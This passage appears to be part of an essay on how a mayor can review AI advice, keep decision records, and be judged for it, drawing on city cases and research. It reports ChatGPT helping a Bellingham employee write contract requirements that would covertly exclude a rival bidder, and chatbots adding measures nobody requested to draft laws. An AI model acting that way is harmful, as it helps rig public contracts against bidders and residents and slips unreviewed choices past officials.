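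The wording of a review task may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a writing task. People missed the fewest errors when prompted to examine the plan's assumptions and the most when prompted with "what if" questions. That difference was modest, and it was the only statistically significant one between the groups. For the drains, the mayor might first ask which rainfall figures the plan assumes, then imagine what could go wrong.

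Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions to others. Elected officials face public scrutiny, so they may take more care than anonymous volunteers, although fear of blame for overriding the system could make them more likely to defer to it.

### What a low override rate can mean

A mayor may rarely override the system because it rarely gives bad advice. If only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only 2% of them, and a 10% override target would force the mayor to reject sound advice. Green reports that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but agreement alone does not show whether the mayor checked the advice.

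A hypothetical example shows how little we can learn from the override rate. Suppose a mayor makes 100 choices about road repairs, each between two options, and a later inspection shows which was better. Before seeing any advice, she picks the better option 70 times. The system recommends it 85 times. Both are right in 60 cases, only the mayor is right in 10, only the system is right in 25, and both are wrong in five. When they agree, she keeps her choice.

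| | Always follows the system | Overrides well | Overrides badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides when only she was right (of 10) | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Overrides when only the system was right (of 25) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Final decisions that were right | 85 | 88 | 78 |

Two mayors override AI recommendations at the same rate but get very different results. The one who overrides well makes only three more good decisions than a mayor who accepts every recommendation, and the one who overrides badly does worse than that mayor.

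A town can directly measure how well its mayor catches bad recommendations by planting some. An auditor could add ten false recommendations to the mayor's pile each year, such as one that leaves a housing estate off the flood map or one that adds up the costs incorrectly. The auditor would keep a sealed list of them and withdraw any the mayor approved before it took effect. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

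If the mayor catches 12 of 20 planted errors over two years, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but it would distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches almost nothing. The auditor should also record how many sound recommendations she refuses, since a mayor who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

The test may overstate how often the official catches errors, because someone who knows about it will probably look harder. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The auditor can plant a wrong cost or a missing street, but not a wrong preference for drains over a sports centre, because that choice has no established right answer to check against.

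When a decision has no known right answer, the auditor can examine what changes the advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a theoretical model of an AI that advises people on politics to show that varying the asker's stated goals and beliefs separately can reveal how much the advice responds to the facts, even if nobody can change the facts themselves. The town clerk could try this with invented askers. It would show whether the system is worth consulting, but not whether the mayor reads its advice critically.

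To find out whether the advice helps, the town also needs decisions made without it. For small jobs such as road repairs, the auditor could pick 30 of the next 100 at random, withhold the system's advice on those, and ask an engineer to judge all the results without knowing which jobs had advice. The mayor's written first choices can't fully replace this comparison, because she may put less effort into them when she knows advice is coming.

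Governments can run such comparisons. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which weaker performers gained the most from AI, while stronger ones mainly worked faster. It warns against relying too heavily on AI for complex analysis. Since the benefit depends on the person and the task, a good result for the town's road engineer would not show that the mayor needs the same help, or that either should rely on AI to decide whether to close a school.

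### A review procedure and its evidence

A town could combine these findings into the following procedure for its larger or riskier decisions.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the recommendation, the mayor writes down her own choice and her main reason. | Partly tested. Experiments that Green cites found a benefit, but none tested mayors. |
| The system submits one short recommendation with at most a dozen factual claims, each with a source. | Partly tested. Human length and speed together made AI less persuasive, and people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources. |
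| The mayor lists the main assumptions, and someone independent of the supplier checks the most important ones against outside evidence. | Prompts about assumptions tested on writing tasks. The outside check is untested. |
| Except in an emergency, she waits a week before signing and then publishes her reasons. | Having to justify a decision has reduced automation bias. The waiting period is untested. |
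| The auditor plants errors and tells her afterwards which ones she missed. | Feedback tested on quiz questions by Jones and colleagues. Planting errors for a mayor is untested. |
| The auditor withholds advice on a random sample of small decisions and reports the comparison to the council each year. | Comparisons of this kind tested in public-sector work, but not with elected officials. |

The order of the first two steps matters because the mayor cannot write down an independent choice once she has read the system's argument. She should also read the recommendation before she talks with the system. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the AI's answer.

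Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and its parts might interfere with one another. For example, a mayor who knows an engineer will check the assumptions may read the recommendation less carefully. The town should therefore first try the procedure on past decisions with planted errors, and compare the results with those of an ordinary reading of the same documents. If a simple checklist for the engineer catches as many errors, the town can use that instead and save the mayor's time.

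The council also needs to decide in advance what it will do if she fails. If she catches only three of 20 planted errors, even reviewing only the 50 riskiest recommendations in the earlier example would cost slightly more than it saved. The council could give the checking to an engineer, or limit the system to forecasts and leave the mayor to choose between the drains and the sports centre without a recommendation.

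## Keeping and publishing the record: what city cases show

An auditor can test a mayor's judgement only if someone has kept a record of the mayor's questions, the AI system's output and what the mayor did next. Few governments deliberately keep such a record. Much of what outsiders know about officials' use of AI comes from a Brazilian councillor who disclosed his own use and from journalists who requested chat logs from American cities.

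### Porto Alegre's water meters

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the water department charging residents to replace stolen meters. In a 49-word prompt, he asked ChatGPT for a municipal law banning the charge and specified that the law should originate "from the legislature and not the executive", as Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reports. ChatGPT produced a complete draft, including the justifications, within seconds. Rosário said the draft contained two measures he had not asked for. The department would have 30 days to replace a stolen meter, and if it missed the deadline, the household would not have to pay its water bill.

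He presented the draft to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. The council approved it unanimously in October, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later he revealed on X that ChatGPT had written it. The Independent describes it as apparently Brazil's first law written entirely by AI. The council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called this a "dangerous precedent" (Singh, 2023, *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT*), but soon changed his mind after reading more about the technology (Slashdot, *Brazilian City Enacts an Ordinance That Was Secretly Written By ChatGPT*).

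Rosário had kept quiet on purpose. Fox News quotes him as saying that if he had revealed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He may be right, but there is no way to check. According to To Vima, he had also deliberately picked a boring subject that he expected to pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the drafting, since the council would probably have passed the same rule whoever wrote it.

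If Rosário had told his colleagues only that ChatGPT wrote the bill, some might have opposed it for that reason alone. The prompt would have been more useful, because by comparing it with the draft they could have seen that Rosário chose to ban the charge but that no councillor chose the 30-day deadline. They could then have asked the water department how long a replacement takes and how much the department would lose in unpaid bills.

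### Councils that knew, and one that did not

Palm Coast, Florida, had a chance to discuss an AI draft before voting on it. In June 2026, Mayor Mike Norris emailed staff an "austerity resolution" that he said AI had generated. It called for cuts including a hiring freeze outside public safety, a four-day week and shorter street lighting hours (FlaglerLive, *Palm Coast Mayor's Radical 'Austerity' Plan*). In the email, Norris warned that "AI doesn't know we have a stormwater fee" (93.1 Coast Country, *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework*).

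Council member Theresa Pontieri found many more problems, and FlaglerLive published her prepared remarks as *Why I Reject Mayor Norris's Flawed, AI-Generated Austerity Budget Proposal*. The draft recommended merging finance with procurement and auctioning surplus vehicles, both of which the city already did. It also listed water and sewers among the services to protect, although property tax, the revenue the city expected to lose, does not pay for them. Norris replied that he had meant the text only as a shell for staff to adapt.

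Knowing that AI wrote the draft may have prompted Pontieri to look for local mistakes, but a council member has good reason to read a list of budget cuts closely anyway. That knowledge also gave her an easy way to criticize the draft, which she called a lazy substitute for hard work. The criticism may be fair to the mayor, but it does not help residents decide whether to turn off the street lights.

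FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that in September 2026 Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, accused colleagues of using AI to write four resolutions, citing an AI detection tool. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had introduced three of them, neither confirmed nor denied it. Detection tools make mistakes, so a saved chat log would have been much better evidence of whether AI wrote the resolutions.

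In December 2025, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, gave ChatGPT another county's draft rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council passed the result 3–0 without knowing that AI had written it, and one member praised the work, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the ordinance referred to a Heavy Industrial district that the city's code lacks. The ordinance also let the city manager approve alternative cooling systems, a power that usually belongs to the planning commission or the council.

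The council repealed the ordinance in May 2026 after a local environmental group objected that there had been no public hearing. Spell said the law may not have required one. The dispute was about procedure and does not show that the AI's mistakes led to the repeal.

Kingsland's water fees are better evidence that a record could have helped officials catch mistakes. In October 2025, ChatGPT offered Spell a formatted ordinance on preventing backflow into the water supply, then a fee resolution, and he answered "yes" to each. The council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance beforehand. But when Transformer later asked him about the fees, he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee, and he said a $25 annual charge should have been a single payment. Over ten years, the owner of one device would pay $250 instead of $25.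 A note that ChatGPT had proposed the fees might have led him to check them.

### What staff asked in Everett and Bellingham

In 2025, two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, concentrates on Everett and Bellingham because they answered fastest and most fully. Most of the thousands of pages concern routine work such as formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Some tasks were more consequential:

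| Task | What staff asked ChatGPT for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a member of Congress | support for a bill on police drones, in a three-sentence prompt | Everett's mayor sent the text without a label |
| Federal grant | answers for a $7 million housing application and more than 20 letters of support | Everett submitted 23 letters, nearly all matching the drafts |
| Public comments | the main themes in 29 comments on Everett's development plan | ChatGPT reported worry about growth, but a staffer saw support for more housing and objected |
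| Development plan | an analysis of racial disparities in housing | a staffer caught repeated errors, and the council later approved updates with long passages of ChatGPT's text |
| Complaint about snow | a reply saying that ploughs had been out | a Bellingham staffer added four words and sent it |

Staff also asked the chatbot about policy, including tenant protections and the best site for Everett's light-rail station. It is often unclear whether they relied on the answers or were just testing it. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, said she did not trust a computer with a decision like where to put the station. Staff caught many errors, such as invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, and Everett's published plan appears to contain no factual mistakes.

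None of the documents the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although Everett had told staff in mid-2024 to label AI material that informed public policy decisions. Washington's guidelines for state employees go further and call for the model, the exact prompt and the name of the human reviewer (Sanford, 2025, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*).

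Everett responded by telling staff to use Microsoft's Copilot unless they obtained an exemption. It also planned to recommend that they cite AI when they used it for more than "mere language refinement". Bellingham, whose draft AI policy borrowed heavily from ChatGPT, let staff choose their tools. Its IT director, Don Burdick, argued that employees who review a chatbot's text take responsibility for it and so don't need to disclose the chatbot's use.

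Burdick's argument is reasonable for a thank-you letter but much weaker for a contract. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes how an employee prepared a competition for new billing software. The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne, and for one that would exclude its rival Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT supplied them without objecting. At least 16 of the 350 final requirements match ChatGPT's text word for word.

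VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract, although it bid about $1 million more than the runner-up, Origin. The logs contain no sign of a financial motive, and staff had already preferred VertexOne after demonstrations, so the wording may not have decided the result. After the reporters got in touch, the city opened an independent investigation, which was still under way in January 2026.

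The requirements looked neutral, and their purpose was clear only from the prompts. The losing bidder would have learned almost nothing from a label saying "drafted with AI", even though it would have been accurate. A lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower.

Since 2023, Seattle has required staff to credit AI when they use a substantial amount of its text. In March 2026, its new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused a citywide rollout of Copilot (KNKX, *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption*, 2026). By May she had decided to let all employees use it, according to Sanford's *Seattle city employees now allowed to use Microsoft's AI Copilot chatbot* (2026). The city also publishes a quarterly *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) on AI use across its departments, including costs and a table of software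 and pilots. Residents can learn from a register like this that the bus planners use an AI system, but they would need a different document to find out what it recommended.

### When the law makes officials hand over a chat

Public-records laws usually depend on what a document is about and who holds it, so a chat with an AI can be a public record just as an email can. Washington State's law covers writing in any form that relates to the conduct of government and that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. In *Chatbot Logs & Record Requests*, Schermetzler (2025), a lawyer writing for the state's public ports, describes requests for chatbot logs as an emerging type of records request. He says he had never used ChatGPT before he wrote the article.

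Washington State lets agencies withhold preliminary drafts and recommendations, but not a document they publicly cite in connection with an official action. A mayor there who announced that the system had chosen the storm drains would probably have to release its recommendation.

In March 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. His department had refused a request for his whole history because it mixed personal and official use, then granted one limited to official use. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The release showed that a minister's prompts can fall under the Act, but a department's decision does not bind other public bodies as a court ruling might. The Act also has an exemption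 for the formulation of government policy, subject to a public interest test, so advice on a pending budget decision might be harder to obtain.

Responses to requests still vary widely. In autumn 2026, a reporter for Transformer sent more than 150 requests to over 120 American local governments. Some cited legal privilege and refused, many were still searching when the article appeared, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell sent all 1,974 sessions from his account.

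A 2026 ruling casts some doubt on broad claims of privilege. In *United States v Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. But that was a criminal case, and a city attorney who used AI to prepare legal advice would have a stronger claim.

These laws help only if someone saved the chat. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job, but the records request produced none of her chats because she had not been logged in. She considered the work "transitory", a category of record that officials can usually discard early, and said she now makes sure to log in. The town's rules should say that advice on a budget or other policy is never transitory, so that the mayor does not have to decide that about her own chats.

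### A decision record for the bus subsidy

A town can avoid most of these disputes by creating the record as it makes the decision. Here is an example record for the bus subsidy, with invented figures. The clerk fills in everything except the mayor's first choice and her reasons.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The yearly bus subsidy, now $0.4 million. The mayor may choose any level up to $2.0 million. |
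| Question | "Which subsidy from $0.4 million to $2.0 million gives the greatest benefit after costs next year, if each bus trip is worth $3?" Published by the mayor on 2 March. |
| Rival wordings | One council group asked for the cheapest way to give every estate an hourly bus. Answer: $1.2 million. |
| System | Version 4.2, with the town's instructions of 10 January. The clerk ran every wording on 16 March. |
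| Data | Passenger counts to December and the bus company's prices, with a digital fingerprint of each file. |
| Mayor's first choice | $1.0 million, because she doubts that demand will keep growing. Written on 15 March. |
| Recommendation | $2.0 million, for 800,000 trips. Full text attached, with nine factual claims and their sources. A second system recommended $1.8 million. |
| Additions nobody asked for | A fare freeze until 2030. The mayor removed it. |
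| Outside check | A transport planner found that the town's last new route drew 20% fewer passengers than forecast. |
| Decision and reasons | $1.0 million, an amendment, signed on 30 March. The forecast leaves too little room for error. |
| Withheld | The bus company's prices, until it signs the contract. The auditor has a copy. |
| Review | The mayor will reconsider if the buses carry 450,000 trips in a year. |

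The mayor's reason is specific enough to check. The system forecast 450,000 trips at $1.0 million and 800,000 at $2.0 million. The extra $1.0 million would buy 350,000 trips, worth $1.05 million at $3 each. If the forecast of extra trips were more than about 5% too high, those trips would be worth less than they cost. A 20% shortfall like the last one would leave 280,000 extra trips, worth $840,000.

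An opponent can still argue that the last route was a special case, or that a trip is worth more than $3. At $4 each, even 280,000 trips would be worth $1.12 million. Residents can use the record to see where they disagree with her.

The record has a field for unrequested additions because officials in Porto Alegre and Kingsland enacted measures that nobody had asked for. The clerk can fill it in by comparing the recommendation with the question. The digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The town also needs to keep the full answer, in case the supplier retires that version of the AI.

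The clerk should publish the question and answers before the mayor decides, as in the procedure for contested questions. If the clerk published them only afterwards, residents would be in the same position as Porto Alegre's councillors, who learned about the prompt after the law had taken effect.

A mayor could also ask an AI to write her reasons. Spell had ChatGPT draft his public apology over the data centre ordinance, then asked it whether the text looked AI-created. The town can't reliably detect AI-written reasons, but the council can ask the mayor to explain hers in person, without notes.

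### Confidentiality, private accounts and length

Some chats contain information that a city should protect. A Bellingham employee pasted in computer code used for tracking homeless encampments, and a detective's chats mentioned an open case. Staff rarely need such details to ask a policy question, so they should leave them out. If the system needs a confidential figure, such as a company's prices, the clerk can publish the rest of the record, explain why the figure is withheld, and give a date for its release.

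The more serious worry is that publicity will discourage officials from asking basic questions. A minister who sees his request for a definition in the press may stop asking and go without the information. The town could therefore publish the official runs automatically and handle the mayor's private drafts under ordinary records law.

Private accounts are harder to deal with. In *Nissen v Pierce County* (2015), Washington's Supreme Court held that work-related text messages on a public employee's private phone can be public records. But the court largely left the search to the employee, who must hand over the relevant messages and may have to explain under oath why they withheld any others. The same approach would probably work for a personal AI account only if its owner was honest and had saved the chats.

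San José, California, tells staff to create a separate account for city work and record each use of generative AI on a form, according to the City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*. Its mayor, Matt Mahan, is open about his own use. O'Brien (2025), in *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*, reports that Mahan's aides ask ChatGPT for talking points before events. It seems easy for someone who uses a chatbot twenty times a day to forget the form, so a city account that saves every chat automatically would be more reliable.

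Officials who keep good records risk more criticism than those who keep none. Everett and Bellingham received most of the coverage because they answered the request well, and Spell's complete archive exposed him to far more scrutiny than a refusal would have. The town can reduce the temptation to hide by letting the mayor cite a recommendation in public only if the clerk put the question to the system. The mayor could still consult a private chatbot, but she couldn't use its answer to claim that an impartial system supported her.

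Complete archives are also too long for most people to read. At three minutes a session, Spell's archive would take about 99 hours to read. The bus record fits on a page or two, with the full text attached. For road repairs, the town could publish one line per job, giving the recommendation, the decision and the reason for any difference. The auditor could then read a random sample in full.

Software can help people find older decisions. In *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center* (Owens, 2026), the mayor of Mableton, Georgia, writes that officials can look up how a similar piece of land was handled in the 1990s before voting on a zoning case. He does not report how often the tool finds the right precedent. A councillor in the town could use a similar tool to find every bus decision in which a mayor overrode the system. But a tool that summarises those decisions could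 get them wrong, as ChatGPT did with the 29 comments in Everett, so it should link every answer to the original record.

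## Judging the official afterwards: blame, elections and remedies

A good decision record shows whether the mayor followed the system's advice and why. Residents may learn only years later whether the advice was sound. They then have to decide how much to blame her, the supplier or the people who run the system.

### Four outcomes

Residents should judge the advice by what people could have known when the mayor received it, because a sound drainage plan can fail in a storm worse than any on record, and the flaws in a bad plan can go unnoticed through ten dry years.

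Suppose the mayor follows good advice and the east side stays dry. She is still accountable for choosing that goal. A west-side resident can ask why dry basements mattered more than a sports centre, and she can't reply that the system chose the drains, because she wrote the question it answered. She deserves credit for the result to the extent that she checked the plan. If she signed it without reading it, most of the credit belongs to whoever built and tested the system.

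If the official follows bad advice, her share of the blame depends on who could have found the mistake. Anyone can check whether a plan's costs add up, so she should answer for signing one whose costs don't. If a consultant's flood map leaves out a housing estate, the consultant is responsible for the error, but she should still have had someone check the map. If the AI supplier knew that its latest version misread rainfall data and told nobody, most of the blame belongs to the supplier. In all three cases she still has to explain what happened and arrange a remedy.

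An official who overrides good advice is almost entirely responsible for that decision, though the supplier may share responsibility if the recommendation's best evidence was hard to find. The auditor should separate mistakes, such as misreading the flood figures, from disagreements. If she accepted the figures and still preferred the sports centre, she made a political choice, which voters can reject but an auditor shouldn't count as an error.

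A mayor who overrides bad advice seldom gets credit for it, because nobody sees the waste she prevented. Her reasons matter here too. If she rejects a faulty drainage plan because she wants the money to go to her brother, who builds sports centres, she has helped the town only by accident. The supplier should correct the fault for the town and warn every other town that uses the same version.

When a public agency runs the system, as AKSHI does with Diella, the agency takes on the supplier's duties. Its director should have to answer questions from elected representatives.

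### Full responsibility and the moral crumple zone

A simpler view is that the official is fully responsible whatever the system did. Residents then always know whom to ask, and the mayor can't send them to a supplier who blames the data. Similarly, American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this kind of rule can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

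One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they wrongly thought too much water was flowing. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, and managers had let a recurring problem with clogged filters continue. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving pilots who were used to monitoring it to fly the plane themselves. The plane crashed within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor and had not yet done so on that plane.

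The mayor has far more control than those pilots had. She has weeks to decide, she writes the question, and she can ask an engineer to check the answer. If she also chose to use the system, it is fair to hold her responsible for the arrangement, even when she had little chance of spotting a particular mistake. But if the council imposes the system on her, adopts the system's plans by default after 30 days and gives her no money for checks, her position is much closer to a pilot's, and the council should be held responsible for putting her in that position.

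The engineer who initials the plan is more likely to become a moral crumple zone. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own safety features were off while that software was driving. Yet the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

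Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early accounts of an accident therefore strongly affect who gets blamed. After a serious failure, the town's auditor should quickly publish a timeline of who knew what, before the mayor and the supplier start assigning blame.

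Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, places responsibility earlier in the process, because other people have fixed a recommendation's objectives, data and trade-offs before a human reviews it. He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or monitoring, from political ones, such as never deciding openly how to weigh fairness against efficiency. The supplier or agency should normally answer first for administrative errors, and the mayor and council for political ones.

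Santoro is mainly concerned with systems that run continuously, such as those that adjust traffic signals. A mayor who asks one question about $2 million can see more of what went into the answer, so she has less of an excuse. But his distinction makes full responsibility more reasonable, because the mayor can share the blame for causing a failure even though she can't pass on her duty to explain it and put it right.

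### Whom people actually blame

American survey experiments in 2021 and 2022 suggest that following the system would not protect a mayor from blame. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In the first round, with more than 2,700 people, a judge who followed an algorithm's advice received about 9 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, than one who decided alone. A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver received about 6 points more.

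Those differences were small, and in a follow-up with 1,423 people they were no longer statistically significant. Participants blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. Some felt that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use their own judgement. When the judge rejected the advice, people who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least.

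In a Chinese experiment, by contrast, 1,098 citizens assigned less blame for an error when AI had made the decision or helped with it (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025). The experiments differed in more than the country, so culture may not explain the different results, and a mayor would be unwise to rely on either one.

More blame also doesn't always lead to more punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers saw people who followed selfish advice as more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a human, but punished them about equally. In the American experiments, the advice did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge either. Residents who tell a pollster they blame the mayor may still re-elect her.

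If the law doesn't recognise an AI as a person, any blame that people place on it has to be reassigned to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI.

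The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company. In the town, the user would be the mayor and the victim would be a resident with a flooded basement. These were private disputes over harm, so they are only indirect evidence about politics, but the result fits Elish's concern that blame moves to the nearest human.

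### Elections as selection and as sanction

Voters judge the mayor at the next election, and Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes two purposes for doing so. They can use the election as a *sanction*, punishing a mayor for a bad term so that mayors have a reason to work harder, or for *selection*, choosing whoever is likely to govern best in the next term.

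Fearon argues that elections are better described as selecting good officials than as punishing bad ones. If the drains fail but the mayor is still more capable than her challenger, voters who remove her will get a less capable mayor. A mayor who knows this has less reason to fear removal. Selection and punishment are compatible, though, if some officials are careful by nature and others only when watched. A failure is then evidence about which kind the mayor is, so removing her can both punish carelessness and improve the next term.

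The Dutch scandal over false accusations of benefit fraud shows how blunt a sanction elections can be. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over it in January 2021, but two months later his party again won the most seats. Voters could not vote on the scandal alone. They also had to weigh the pandemic and many other issues, and may have preferred Rutte to the alternatives.

### What voters can infer from results

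Even voters who care only about the mayor's use of AI struggle to learn much from the results. Suppose half of all officials are diligent and half are careless, and 5% of the system's advice is wrong. Diligent officials catch 60% of the errors but also refuse 5% of the sound advice. Careless ones always follow the system. For now, we also assume that sound advice always turns out well and wrong advice badly. The table shows what happens when each group receives 2,000 recommendations.

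| What voters see | Diligent | Careless | Chance that the official is diligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, good result | 1,805 | 1,900 | 49% |
| Followed, bad result | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Refused sound advice | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| Refused wrong advice | 60 | 0 | 100% |

Diligent officials account for 40 of the 140 bad results that follow from accepting advice, or about 29%. A single failure should therefore considerably reduce voters' confidence in the mayor. A good result hardly changes it, because both kinds of official usually do the same thing when the advice is sound. About 93% of all decisions are uneventful in this way.

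A long run of agreement is more informative. After 20 uneventful decisions without a refusal, the chance that the official is diligent falls to about 26%, since a diligent official would probably have refused something by then. This assumes that diligent officials sometimes refuse sound advice. If they never did, the chance would stay at 50%. Voters are unlikely to know which is true of their mayor.

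Luck also makes failures less informative. Suppose sound advice turns out badly 10% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. If a mayor followed the system and the result was bad, the chance that the mayor is diligent is then 44%, compared with 29% without luck.

The table also makes refusals look better than they are, because it leaves out officials who refuse advice for bad reasons. Suppose 45% of officials are diligent, 45% are careless, and the other 10% are stubborn and refuse 30% of all advice at random. If a refusal proves right, the chance that the official is diligent rises from 45% to 90%. If it proves wrong, the chance falls only to 43%. So voters should be slow to condemn a mayor for one mistaken override, even though it may be her most visible mistake.

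Under the original assumptions, if each official makes 20 big decisions in a term and voters remove anyone who followed advice that failed, they will remove 64% of the careless officials but also 33% of the diligent ones. Of the officials who remain, 65% will be diligent. If only a quarter of the failures become public before the election, the diligent share falls to 54%, barely better than choosing at random.

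Voters would learn much more from the planted errors described earlier. A careless official who always follows the system would catch none of 20, while a diligent one would catch about 12. The auditor should publish the official's score before the election.

### When following the system is the safe choice

Voters' beliefs about the advice can also affect what the mayor does. In 2001, the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of *pandering*, in which a leader chooses the policy voters think is best for them despite knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, illustrates it with California governor Earl Warren. Facing re-election in 1950, Warren proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff.

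Shotts and Scott Ashworth later explained the incentive with a model. In it, voters re-elect a leader who makes a popular choice unless they learn it was wrong, but re-elect one who makes an unpopular choice only if they learn it was right.

If residents trust the system, its published recommendation becomes the popular choice. Suppose the mayor is 90% sure that the recommended drainage plan is bad, and there is a 20% chance that voters will find out whether it is before the election. If she accepts the plan, she loses only if voters learn it was bad, so her chance of re-election is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%. If she rejects it, she wins only if they learn it was bad, so her chance is 18%.

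Even if she were certain, refusing would help her only if voters had a more than 50% chance of finding out. For road repairs, which show results quickly, that chance might be 80%. Refusing bad advice would then give her a 72% chance of re-election, against 28% for following it. The pressure to follow bad advice is therefore greatest on decisions with slow results. This pressure may be greater than these figures suggest, because the town never builds a plan she refuses, so voters can't see how it would have failed.

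Real voters are less mechanical than those in the model and care about other things. But the model shows a drawback of publishing the recommendation, which otherwise helps residents judge the mayor. Publishing a second system's answer, and the answers to alternative wordings of the question, should reduce this problem. If the systems disagree, residents have less reason to assume that either choice is right.

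An attentive newspaper usually discourages pandering, but Snyder explains that it can sometimes encourage pandering instead. If journalists occasionally criticise good decisions by mistake, a mayor may avoid an unpopular choice that she thinks is right. A paper that criticises her only on overwhelming evidence can leave her freer to make that choice. A reporter who treats every override as a scandal could also deter her from making it, so it would be better for reporters to ask for her reasons first.

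The mayor may also have an incentive to reject good advice. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts show that a leader can sometimes gain from a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters. A mayor who is behind in the polls might override a sound plan to look independent.

Sharing the decision with a council doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who have private evidence about the best policy and discuss it before deciding. Under some conditions, they misrepresent that evidence to steer their colleagues towards a popular policy. A councillor who has heard from an engineer that the drainage plan misses a street might keep quiet if the plan is popular, so the engineer should report to the whole council in writing.

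### Whether voters accept AI in political decisions

Following the system's recommendation protects an official from blame only if voters think the system deserves to be followed. In a 2019 survey by IE University, about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make policy decisions instead of politicians. That result predates the wide availability of chatbots and is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since studied the conditions under which people accept AI.

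People generally prefer AI to assist human decision-makers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)* reviews a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but more acceptable when it supported officials than when it replaced them, and consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. The review also cites a 2020 global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people who buy such systems may therefore overestimate how welcome the systems are.

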